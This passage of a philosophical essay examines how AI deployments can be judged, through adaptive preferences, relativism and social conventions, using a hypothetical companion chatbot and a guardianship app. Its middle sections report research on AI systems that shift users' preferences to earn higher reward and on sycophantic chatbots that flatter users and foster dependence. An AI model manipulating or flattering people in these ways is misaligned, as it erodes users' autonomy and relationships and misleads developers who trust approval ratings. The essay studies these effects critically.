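In the variant of case B, no filter helps, because even the adults whom the app keeps at home approve of it for themselves. A critic may suspect that their preferences have adapted to their situation. The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, through a process he neither controls nor notices. Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, as when someone who cannot afford to travel sets out to develop an interest in local history.

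Adaptation is a problem for anyone who measures a deployment by satisfied preferences. Suppose a woman wants to make ten trips a year and her guardian approves two, so her preferences are 20 per cent satisfied. After several years she wants only two trips, and he still approves two. Her preferences are now fully satisfied, though she travels no more than before.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives a real example of Amartya Sen's point that people can become reconciled to deprivation. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy or feel angry about them. Afterwards they began to demand clean water and electricity, so a satisfaction survey would have recorded a decline.

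Not every adapted preference is suspect, however. People adjust their hopes as they age, and many would be unhappier and no wiser if they did not. Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that people can have good reason to act on such preferences, particularly when they endorse them on reflection. Some of the adults in the variant may have thought about leaving and decided they like their town.

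We could try to find out by letting them travel freely for a year and seeing whether they go. But someone who has never travelled alone may stay at home from habit or fear, and someone who does go may develop a taste for travel. *Constructive Alignment* cites decades of research finding that how people are asked for their preferences affects their answers, and concludes that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. The trial would show what the adults want after a year of freedom, which may not be what they wanted before it.

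Nussbaum looks beyond preferences to a list of capabilities that every person should have, including being able to move freely from place to place. By that standard the app is objectionable even if everyone likes it. This verdict may well be right, but it comes from a view about what people should be able to do, so a preferentist cannot simply adopt it.

### What people would want if they were informed

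A preferentist may be able to discount suspect approval by counting informed preferences instead of actual ones. Harsanyi proposes counting a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

This works fairly well for the users in case A who would never have started if they had known how the next two years would go. Their mistake was about facts, so accurate information would have been enough for them to refuse, without relying on anyone else's view of the good life.

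In case B, the guardians might learn that relatives who travel nearly always come home safely. Some would then approve more trips, and a few might decide that they should not be making the decision at all. But a guardian who thinks his sister owes him obedience could know everything about her journey and still refuse to allow it. He has made no factual error, and his refusal follows logically from his belief.

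Anyone who idealises preferences therefore faces a dilemma. If the procedure corrects only errors of fact and logic, objectionable preferences can survive it. The guardian keeps his, and an adult in the variant may read every available book about life elsewhere and still not want to go. If the procedure is richer, we might ask what she would want if she had grown up with the same freedoms as her guardian, without pressure from her family, and thought of herself as his equal. She would then probably want to decide for herself. But we chose those conditions because we already think freedom and equality are good, so the result depends on values we built into the procedure.

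Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a similar problem in proposals to align AI with one privileged set of preferences, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer) and methods that correct for cognitive biases. These proposals require someone to decide which preferences are correct, and that is a normative choice.

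A preferentist could let each person choose the conditions. If a woman says she would trust her own judgement more after a year away from her family, we can use the preferences she would have then. This avoids imposing values on her and is probably the best way to preserve the idea that her own preferences matter. But it helps least with the people the critic worries about most. A woman who has fully accepted her guardian's authority may say she would trust her judgement more after discussing the matter with him.

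### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also have views about what they want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. *Constructive Alignment* treats preferences more generally as layered, with immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values that can conflict. Preferences about which motives should guide one's life belong among the longer-term commitments.

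A user in case A may prefer the chatbot to his friends every evening while also wanting to be someone who keeps his friends. If the chatbot strengthens the first preference at the expense of the second, his own preferences alone give him grounds to reject it. But if the chatbot could be modified to respect both, he may have grounds only for modifying it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this conflict in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They asked whether a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. Even the most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated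 conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of these three effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

Sharma and colleagues also found users who sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These users seem to have judged their own behaviour by a standard that a rating would not have recorded. But the study does not show how many users who gave a thumbs-up later felt regret, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer to the assistant.

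Preferences about preferences can also support a deployment that a critic wants to reject. A restless adult in case B may think a good sister would be content at home, and hope the app will help her become content. In the variant, her wish to be content may be as much a product of her circumstances as the contentment itself. We could ask whether she wants to have that wish, but we have no reason to expect adaptation to stop at any particular level.

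### How a system can produce its own approval

Adaptation is more troubling when the system under evaluation causes it. Carroll and colleagues model this with a modified Markov decision process. In the ordinary version, an AI system's actions change the state of the world, and a single reward function scores each step. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

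In their main example, a system can either do nothing or expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 by both, and that the system exposes him three times in a row. He judges the first exposure by his original preferences and the next two by his new ones.

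| Preferences used to judge the system | First exposure | Second exposure | Third exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob had at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Those Bob has at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Those Bob has at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Compared with doing nothing, the system fails by Bob's earlier preferences but passes by his later ones. Case A may be similar. Before the chatbot arrived, its users might have been horrified at an evening routine without other people, but two years later they are happy with it.

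Common AI training methods tend to use the more lenient standards. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems, which learn from each click as it happens, to the second row of the table. They compare RLHF to the third, because labellers judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

They also prove that a system judged moment by moment will have an incentive to change people's preferences under fairly simple conditions. The theorem covers a person with two possible sets of preferences and a change that the system can cause but not reverse. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, then over a long enough period its best strategy is to cause the change. For example, if a chatbot loses 100 units of reward at first by weakening a user's interest in his friends, but then gains one extra unit a day,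 it recovers the loss in 100 days and is 630 units ahead after two years. Nobody has to intend this result, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would see them improve.

We shouldn't always defer to people's earlier preferences either. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed his initial preferences would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet although he will dislike the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him indefinitely, even as he grew more miserable.

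The mathematics also doesn't show which kinds of influence are bad. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a tutor who teaches a reluctant boy to love reading. Most people would side with the boy's later preferences but with Bob's earlier ones, and they would have to justify the difference with something other than the rewards, such as whether the influence involved deception.

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing between earlier and later preferences. A system is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach, its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing:

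EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Carroll and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with the status quo, in which the system does not exist, so the test bears directly on whether to deploy. The system that influences Bob fails because −300 is less than 0. Only inaction passes in his case, and they suggest that developers who get such a result should reflect on whether to build the system at all.

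The test might even reject the app when everyone approves of it. If the adults at home could come to love travelling, the app fails if someone in that state of mind would rather ask permission by telephone. This objection would rest on preferences alone, although nobody has those preferences yet. But any reachable set of preferences would then be enough to reject a deployment. The reading tutor would fail as well, since the boy's original preferences count against it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may be too conservative and may favour inaction. It is better suited to identifying deployments that need further justification than to ruling them out.

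### Experiments with flattering chatbots

The model shows that a system could produce its own approval, but not that existing chatbots do. The closest experimental evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. On average, 11 leading models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

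They then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one.

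| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the apparent source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. A developer who relied on those ratings would choose the version that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

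The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so some of the difference may reflect criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They also measured Americans' intentions straight after a single exchange, and do not show whether anyone later failed to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses two of these problems. It compares a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. The longest study assigned 1,364 Americans to one of these two chatbots, a third that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

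Users of the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, slightly below the 5.70 reported by users of the neutral chatbot, but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that criticism may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone differs from being unwilling to apologise.

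Ibrahim and colleagues also found a gap between what people say they want from AI and what they choose. They asked 228 people what mattered in a conversation about a personal problem. Those rating a conversation with an AI put much less weight on emotional support and validation than those rating one with someone close to them. But when 500 other people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. Because the studies used different people, they do not show that anyone's preferences changed, but they suggest that a company would get a different answer by asking people in advance than by letting them try the product.

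For a critic of case A, the three-week trial is the most relevant of these studies, but it gives more support for repairing the deployment than for rejecting it. The trial found a difference in social satisfaction between users of two chatbots, and the obvious remedy is to deploy the neutral one. Participants without a chatbot completed only the opening and closing surveys, not the weekly ones that tracked social satisfaction. To justify rejecting the chatbot altogether, a critic would need to know how its users' friendships would have fared without it, over a period closer to two years than three weeks.

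## Relativism about values and who may judge a deployment

A preferentist who rejects the travel app in case B relies on the principle that everyone's preferences count equally, and many people in the community may not accept it. A defender of the app could reply that the principle holds in the critic's society but not in his, so she should leave his community alone. His reply runs together three claims:

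1. Diversity: societies differ in their values.
2. Relativity: value judgements are true only relative to some standard.
3. Non-interference: people in one society ought not to condemn or interfere with the practices of another.

Diversity is a factual claim that almost nobody disputes. It does not establish relativity, because societies have also disagreed about what causes disease, and some were mistaken. Non-interference is a moral claim. A non-relativist can accept it, perhaps because outsiders tend to do more harm than good, and a relativist can reject it.

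### Why relativism does not require tolerance

The best-known attack on deriving tolerance from relativism is Bernard Williams's *Interlude* (1972), a short chapter on what he calls "vulgar" relativism. Applied to case B, the reasoning he criticises goes like this:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. The app is right for the community that uses it.
3. So it is wrong for outsiders to condemn the app or interfere with it.

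The word "wrong" in step 3 is supposed to apply to everyone, but step 1 rules this out. A consistent relativist can say that interference is wrong for the community, but that gives outsiders no reason to hold back. Or he can say that it is wrong for the outsiders' own society, but this depends on what that society values. If its members believe in helping adults whose families confine them, by their standards they may be right to interfere. More generally, as Williams argues, societies that disagree about morality can also disagree about how to treat other societies' moralities.

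He thinks an ambiguity makes the argument seem better than it is. People start with a relative statement, that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti of West Africa. They take this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and end up saying that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, though neither of these later statements is relative.

Williams also doubts that people could set aside their moral reactions when they encounter another society. Cortez's soldiers in Mexico were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. Williams finds it absurd to dismiss this as narrow-mindedness, since their horror showed that they regarded the Aztecs as fellow human beings, which their conduct did not always show. Even if the Spanish had no right to be in Mexico, that would not discredit their reaction. A burglar who finds the householder trying to murder somebody is not obliged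 to stand by because he is trespassing. Similarly, a foreign company may have had no right to enter the community in case B, but this does not settle what it should do once it sees how guardians use the app.

None of this shows that outsiders should interfere. Williams accepts that many people have interfered without understanding what they saw, and that their interference was often more brutal than the practices they meant to stop. He also takes seriously the possibility that ending one practice would damage much else in a society. A guardian might similarly argue that supervised travel holds the community together. This is trivially true if "the community" means a group of people who believe in supervision, and almost certainly false if it means the people themselves and their descendants, who would survive without an app. The interesting claim between these two is that families would lose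 something important that they could not replace. That claim would need evidence, and critics would still have to weigh the loss against the relatives' freedom.

### Whose standards count

Relativism leaves open whose standards matter. David Lyons distinguished two answers in a 1976 article, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009) summarise. Under agent's-group relativism, an act is right if and only if it fits the norms of the acting person's group. Under appraiser's-group relativism, a moral judgement is valid if and only if it fits the norms of the judging person's group.

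The table applies both views to case B, assuming that the outsider's society condemns guardianship over adults.

| Judgement | Agent's-group relativism | Appraiser's-group relativism |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider says that the guardians are wrong to use the app | False | True |
| A guardian says that they are not wrong to use it | True | True |
| A relative who objects says that they are wrong to use it | False | False, if her group is the whole community |
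| A guardian says that people abroad are wrong to let their sisters travel alone | False | True |

Agent's-group relativism is less permissive than it may sound. Shelly Kagan points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that if the code of the relevant society permits an act, then anyone who says otherwise "is simply mistaken". The outsider who says the guardians are acting wrongly is therefore making a factual mistake. So is the relative who wants to leave town, since she and her guardian belong to the same community. She is right that he is doing wrong only if he breaks a norm the community already has. This seems a serious problem for the view, because people who object to their own society's norms would always be wrong until the norms changed.

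This view comes closest to the claim that only the norms of the users' culture apply to a deployment. It does not quite imply that claim, because the company that decides to sell the guardians the app is also acting. If the company's staff belong to a society that condemns guardianship, selling the app is wrong even though using it is not. Lyons adds that one person can belong to several groups with conflicting norms. If an engineer on the project grew up in the community and moved abroad, her work on the app could be both right and wrong.

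Under appraiser's-group relativism, the outsider can truly say that the app is wrong, so the view does not support the conclusion that nobody can correctly judge the deployment wrong. But the guardian also speaks truly when he says that the app is not wrong. If they are talking about the same thing, the app is both wrong and not wrong, which is a contradiction.

Relativists can avoid the contradiction by reinterpreting what people mean. Perhaps the outsider means that the app violates her group's norms, and the guardian means that it does not violate his group's norms. Both statements can be true, but then the two no longer disagree. Similarly, two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

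A relativist may answer that they still disagree in attitude, because she opposes the app and he supports it. Lyons objects that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs. If the outsider believes only that the app violates her own group's norms, it is unclear why she would be in conflict with someone whose group has different norms. The course notes compare moral judgements with tastes. A man who hates peanut butter can still hate it after he realises that his dislike is a fact about him and not about peanut butter, but someone who comes to see her moral judgements the same way may feel less sure of them.

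In a dispute about deployment, though, the conflict does not depend only on how people interpret their words. The guardians either have the app or they do not, so the outsider and the guardian cannot both get what they want. This is enough for real opposition, but it does not make either of them mistaken. (The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, mentions that relativists might add a non-relative vocabulary for assessing other people's claims. This resembles quasi-realism, which explains talk of moral truth as a way of expressing attitudes.)

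Another response is to say that both judgements are justified, not that both are true. Lyons finds this coherent but does not think it amounts to relativism. Two forecasters with different evidence can both be justified when one predicts rain and the other sun, but one of them will still be wrong. A defender of the app who takes this position admits that the guardians might be wrong as well.

The choice between Lyons's two views matters less in case A. The company and the chatbot's users and critics may all belong to one society, in which most people value friendship. The same norms then apply under both views, and the argument is about what those norms imply. A critic could say that the company profits from weakening friendships, which most people there value, and the company could reply that the same society lets adults decide how to spend their evenings.

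### People outside the agreement

Harman tried to state relativism in a way that escapes Williams's objection. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; Spanish version, *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015), he argues that morality arises from implicit agreements. A group has such an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles, on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. Nobody has to sign anything or remember agreeing. Harman says an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, just as a dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general. On his view, it makes no sense to ask whether an act is wrong without referring to some agreement.

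Harman supports this with an explanation of why most people think it is more important not to harm others than to help them. Everyone gains if nobody harms anyone, whether they are rich or poor, strong or weak. But the rich and strong would provide most of the help under a strong duty of mutual aid and get little in return, so they agree only to a weaker one. He means this to explain the view, not to defend it. If he is right, the norms in case B may also reflect a bargain in which the guardians had more power.

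Harman applies his relativism only to what he calls inner judgements, which say that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong of him to do it. Such a judgement implies that the person had a reason to act differently, and that the speaker and her audience endorse that reason. Harman writes its logical form as

Ought(A, D, C, M)

where A is the agent, D is a type of act, C is the considerations in view and M is a set of motivating attitudes, such as the intention to keep an agreement. It means roughly that, given these attitudes and considerations, D is what A has most reason to do. Suppose that a guardian intends to act for his sister's good, and that a job in the next town would be good for her. Then he ought to approve her trip. But if he cares only about his own authority, nothing in M supports approving it, and the judgement that he ought to do so does not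 apply to him.

Harman accepts this consequence even in extreme cases. He imagines a contented hired killer who has learned since childhood to respect only his criminal "family". He claims it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill a bank manager, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and an enemy, send the police after him, and say it is terrible that such killings happen. Harman's relativism concerns only what someone ought to do, not what ought to be the case. He neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others.

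He also compares two societies in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. In one, the basic moral agreement contains principles that count against slavery, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Once somebody exposes the myth, both outsiders and members can say the owners ought to free their slaves. In the other, the agreement contains no such principles. Outsiders can call that society unjust and say slavery ought not to exist there, but they can't say the owners are wrong to keep slaves.

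The variant of case B in which everyone approves of the app could be like either society. The community may believe that capable adults should run their own lives but that these relatives are incapable. If the relatives turn out to manage well, then by the community's own principles the guardians ought to stop using the app. If the community has no such belief about capable adults, a critic can say only that the arrangement is unjust and that the app ought not to exist. Harman thinks even an agreement without explicit principles against slavery is under some pressure to change, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to their birth. But habit and self-interest may outweigh the wish for consistency unless the slaves organise and threaten to rebel. The adults in the variant are content, so they are unlikely to exert that kind of pressure.

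A critic can reject a deployment, however, without saying that guardians act wrongly. She can judge that the app ought not to be in use, and Harman's relativism does not apply to that kind of judgement. She can also make an inner judgement about the company, whose staff may share her moral agreement even if its customers do not.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman defends his restriction with an argument from two assumptions:

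1. A moral demand applies to someone only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance of non-moral facts, a failure to think something through, or a mental defect such as irrationality.
2. Some people reject a moral demand that applies to others, without any of these failings and without accepting some deeper demand that explains the difference.

It follows that different people can be subject to fundamentally different moral demands. Much of case B could still hold, because a guardian who refuses permission out of a false belief that trains are dangerous is subject to a demand that he would accept if he knew the facts. The demand does not apply to a guardian who understands everything and still refuses.

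The first assumption is the more doubtful. Harman says that if a moral demand applies to someone, he must have a compelling reason to obey it. Harman considers the reply that a reason can justify an act without being able to motivate the person, but dismisses the distinction as ad hoc. But Lyons explains more simply why we hesitate to tell the hired killer what he ought to do. We may think we cannot influence him, or that it is unfair to judge him by standards that are not his. Neither thought implies that our standards do not apply to him. And a woman whose brother keeps her at home does not seem to misuse language when she says that he ought to let her go, whatever he cares about.

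### Anthropologists and oppressive governments

Relativists have also looked for ways to oppose a government without claiming that their own values bind everyone. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a statement for the association in 1947 in response to a UNESCO survey on human rights. The survey supported the United Nations commission preparing a universal declaration. The association asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America.

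The *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) argues that respecting individuals requires respecting cultural differences, because individuals develop their personalities through their culture. It also claims that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". By that standard, if their community defines freedom to include a guardian's permission, the adults in case B are free and the relatives who object misunderstand their own situation.

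Two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, the association could hardly recommend respect for every political system. It suggested that where a state denied its citizens political participation or set out to conquer weaker peoples, people could appeal to underlying cultural values to make the citizens see what their government was doing. This internal criticism works only if the culture has values that oppose the government's conduct, and the statement gave no reason to expect that it always would.

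The anthropologist Julian Steward attacked this passage the following year. He suspected that it was a loophole meant to exclude Germany from the tolerance that the rest of the statement recommended, and thought it undermined the whole position. In his view, anthropologists could tolerate everything and not intervene, or they could oppose intolerance and conquest, but they could not claim scientific authority for doing some of each. Steward seems right that the exception needs a value judgement. Someone has to decide that the underlying values are the culture's real ones, even though the government and its supporters belong to the same culture.

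*Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a handout from Pomona College, separates three arguments in the statement. The first is that some values, including individual freedom, are universal, and that leaving other cultures alone is the best way to realise them. The second is the political argument that Europeans had behaved so badly toward other peoples that any barrier against them was welcome. The third, the only relativist one, is that each culture should define its members' rights because moral standards differ. The first two arguments give outsiders a reason for restraint, but both allow exceptions when restraint would do more harm.

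The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. In a 1999 declaration, it accepted an ethical responsibility to protest when any society denies people the opportunity to realise their humanity, and it took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its starting point. An anthropologist who followed the declaration could object to the app in case B on behalf of the relatives, but she would have to give up the view that their society defines their freedom.

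### Aligning a system to each user's outlook

Developers could avoid disputes between cultures by letting each system follow the values of whoever operates it. In her lecture slides *AI and Value Alignment*, the philosopher Katja Maria Vogt (2025) raises three objections. Such a system could become an echo chamber for its operator's views. It could serve someone who intends something horrible. And following every individual operator's outlook "amounts to relativism", which she describes roughly as the view that all beliefs are true. She considers that view obviously flawed, partly because contradictory beliefs cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same respect.

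Few philosophical relativists would accept her definition. Harman, for example, thinks people can be mistaken about what their own agreement implies, and that an agreement can be incoherent. More importantly, helping people with different outlooks does not require believing that all of them are right. A librarian can find books for both a Catholic and an atheist without taking a position on whether God exists.

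Vogt's charge is stronger when a system gives moral advice. Suppose a guardian and an outsider both ask an assistant whether it is wrong to stop an adult from travelling. If the assistant answers no to the guardian and yes to the outsider, its answers contradict each other, unless it is only telling each user what follows from that user's own values. The developers could have the assistant explain this, but then neither user would learn whether the practice is wrong.

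The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends a form of preference alignment that does not depend on any such answers. In a reply that Nathan Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that nobody he knows in the field wants to install a single set of human values in a machine. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while remaining uncertain about the prediction. In principle, a machine could have billions of these predictive models, one for everyone on Earth. By "value" he means only how desirable something is to someone, "from pizza to paradise", and he prefers the word "preferences" so that nobody mistakes this for a moral theory.

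Understood this way, preference alignment is a policy for living with disagreement, and it can be a good policy whether or not moral judgements are relative. Russell gives the example of an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utility. If its action affects only people in China, or only Americans, the choice will reflect the values of the people affected. When it affects both groups and they want different things, someone has to make a trade-off, whether an AI system, the United Nations or a company.

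But the policy is not neutral, because its rule that everybody's utility counts equally applies even to people who reject it, just as the vulgar relativist's rule of tolerance does. Russell also says that if someone's religious belief requires killing you for no other good reason, your right to life always takes priority. Like Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences, this limit does not come from adding up preferences. In case B, members of the community disagree with each other, so a system cannot simply reflect the community's values. Someone has to decide how much a guardian's wish to control his sister should count against her wish to leave, and whether her freedom to travel should be protected in the way Russell protects the right to life.

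### Pluralism without relativism

Vogt suggests that alignment could instead exclude some outlooks as pernicious and accept several others. In *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Margit Sutrop (2020) defends such a view and distinguishes it from relativism. Relativists think that what is right depends on the society, and subjectivists think it depends on the individual. Pluralists think that some moral questions have no single right answer, because there are several ultimate values and no common measure for ranking them. But they think other questions do have a right answer, and that whole societies can get it wrong. Sutrop therefore wants alignment to begin with what people should not do. She also criticises Russell's focus on preferences, because some customers might want a self-driving car that ignores traffic lights.

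To explain how values can be both plural and objective, she draws on the philosopher John Kekes, who separates primary values from secondary ones. Any good life requires primary values, which come from needs all people share. They include goods of the self, intimacy and social order. Secondary values depend on a particular tradition or person. For example, every society needs some form of intimacy, but sexual customs vary. When secondary values conflict, Kekes recommends tracing them to the primary values they serve.

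Critics of case A can draw on Kekes's distinction. If intimacy is a primary value, users who have lost nearly all their human ties lack something they need, even if they do not miss it. The company might reply that talking to a chatbot is a new form of intimacy, as letter-writing once was. The distinction does not settle whether that is true, but it makes this a question about human needs rather than about how highly users rate the product.

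Case B is harder because both sides can appeal to primary values. The relatives can say that they need some control over their own lives, and the guardians can say that supervision maintains social order. A pluralist might conclude that several ways of balancing the two are acceptable, but that a system in which one adult can confine another with a single tap is not. That conclusion would need a defence. Sutrop expects people to agree more easily about what is wrong than about what is good. This is plausible for murder, but many societies have accepted slavery, which she lists among the things that we should be able to condemn. If the slave-owners were wrong, they were wrong even though many people disagreed. Sutrop's pluralism therefore needs the facts about human nature to support moral conclusions that some people reject, and a relativist will deny that the facts can do this.

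### Opposing the app as a relativist

Suppose a company is considering whether to sell the app to the community in the variant of case B, and one of its directors is an appraiser's-group relativist who believes that adults should decide for themselves where to go. Her relativism gives her no reason to set this belief aside when she votes, and she can sincerely oppose the sale. She can also argue with the other directors from standards they share with her, and with the guardians from any they share with her, such as a duty to act for their relatives' good.

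If the guardians know the facts, apply their own principles consistently and still want the app, she can tell them that they are wrong by her standards, but they can agree and still want it. She cannot claim that they have made a mistake they have reason to correct. This may not matter for the company's decision, because the directors need only a reason that they accept. It matters more if she becomes a regulator and wants to take the app away from guardians who already use it. They will ask what authority her standards have over them, and as a relativist she can answer only that her society accepts those standards.

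## Values as social conventions, and alignment to cultural norms

Conventionalists think all values come from social agreement or practice, so they would not expect the regulator's standards to have any authority beyond that. But they can be fairly precise about what a social practice is, which makes it possible to ask whether a deployment fits one.

### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in *Convention* (1969). He starts from coordination problems, in which each person does best by matching what others do. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either works. A convention is a regularity in how a group solves such a problem. Roughly, it has four features:

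1. Nearly everyone in the group conforms to it.
2. Nearly everyone expects the others to conform.
3. They prefer to conform as long as the others do, and would have conformed to some alternative if the others had done that instead.
4. All of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The expectations sustain the convention without police to enforce it. The alternative in the third condition also matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most philosophers who write about conventions take them to be "up to us", since neither human nature nor the rest of nature determines which ones we have.

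A convention can be stable and still be bad for some of the people who follow it. Suppose a guardian in case B either expects his sister to ask permission before a trip or expects only notice, and she can do either. The table gives his payoff first and hers second, where 0 is what each would get if nobody supervised travel.

| | She asks permission | She gives notice |
|---|---|---|
| He expects a request | 3, −1 | −4, −4 |
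| He expects a notice | −4, −4 | 2, 3 |

They quarrel when their expectations clash, because either she leaves without the permission he thinks she needs, or she misses her train waiting for an answer he doesn't know she expects. If the custom is to ask permission, she gets −1, which is worse than having no custom. But she would get −4 if she alone switched to giving notice, so she asks. He has no reason to change either. The custom therefore persists, even though it harms her and gives the two of them a total of 2 instead of the 5 they would get from the other custom.

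Some practices in case B may not fit Lewis's definition, because a relative might prefer to leave whatever the other relatives do. Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), covers such cases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her later books, explains that she treats norms as rules people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow them (empirical expectations) and believe others think they should too (normative expectations). Sometimes they also expect punishment if they don't comply. A relative who would stop asking permission if the others stopped, or if nobody minded, is following a social norm, while one who would keep asking regardless is acting on a personal conviction.

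Under either definition, a community can have a norm that few of its members like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. So a company that shows its app fits the norms in case B has shown something about what people there do and expect. A conventionalist who thinks this makes the deployment acceptable still has to explain why.

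### Appropriateness instead of alignment

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, is one detailed attempt to base AI ethics on social norms. It proposes that developers think less about alignment and more about appropriateness, or acting as the situation requires. For example, a comedy-writing assistant can make jokes that would be out of place from a customer-service assistant.

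In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a widespread conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. An observer would therefore find the norms in case B by watching what happens to relatives who leave without asking. People can state some norms as rules, but they can't do this for others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

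In a later essay, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, the same group (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) attacks what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single set of beliefs and values. The group compares this axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues would rather assume that deep disagreements are permanent and ask how people can live together despite them.

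Leibo and colleagues think this would make AI safer for several reasons. Developers can never specify everything that people want, so even a carefully built system will be somewhat misaligned, and society needs ways to contain the resulting conflicts. A system that imposes one community's standards on everyone will provoke resistance and erode trust, when managing powerful AI will require cooperation. Developers who believe they have found the true values may also treat anyone who disagrees as merely confused. If they reached those values through a long abstract argument, a small early error could make their conclusions badly wrong. And since some humans or AI systems will probably seek power whatever developers do, Leibo and colleagues want many overlapping institutions that can stop any one person or system from dominating the rest.

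They recommend giving AI systems more information about their setting, letting communities customise the systems they use, updating systems continually in response to approval and disapproval, and dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

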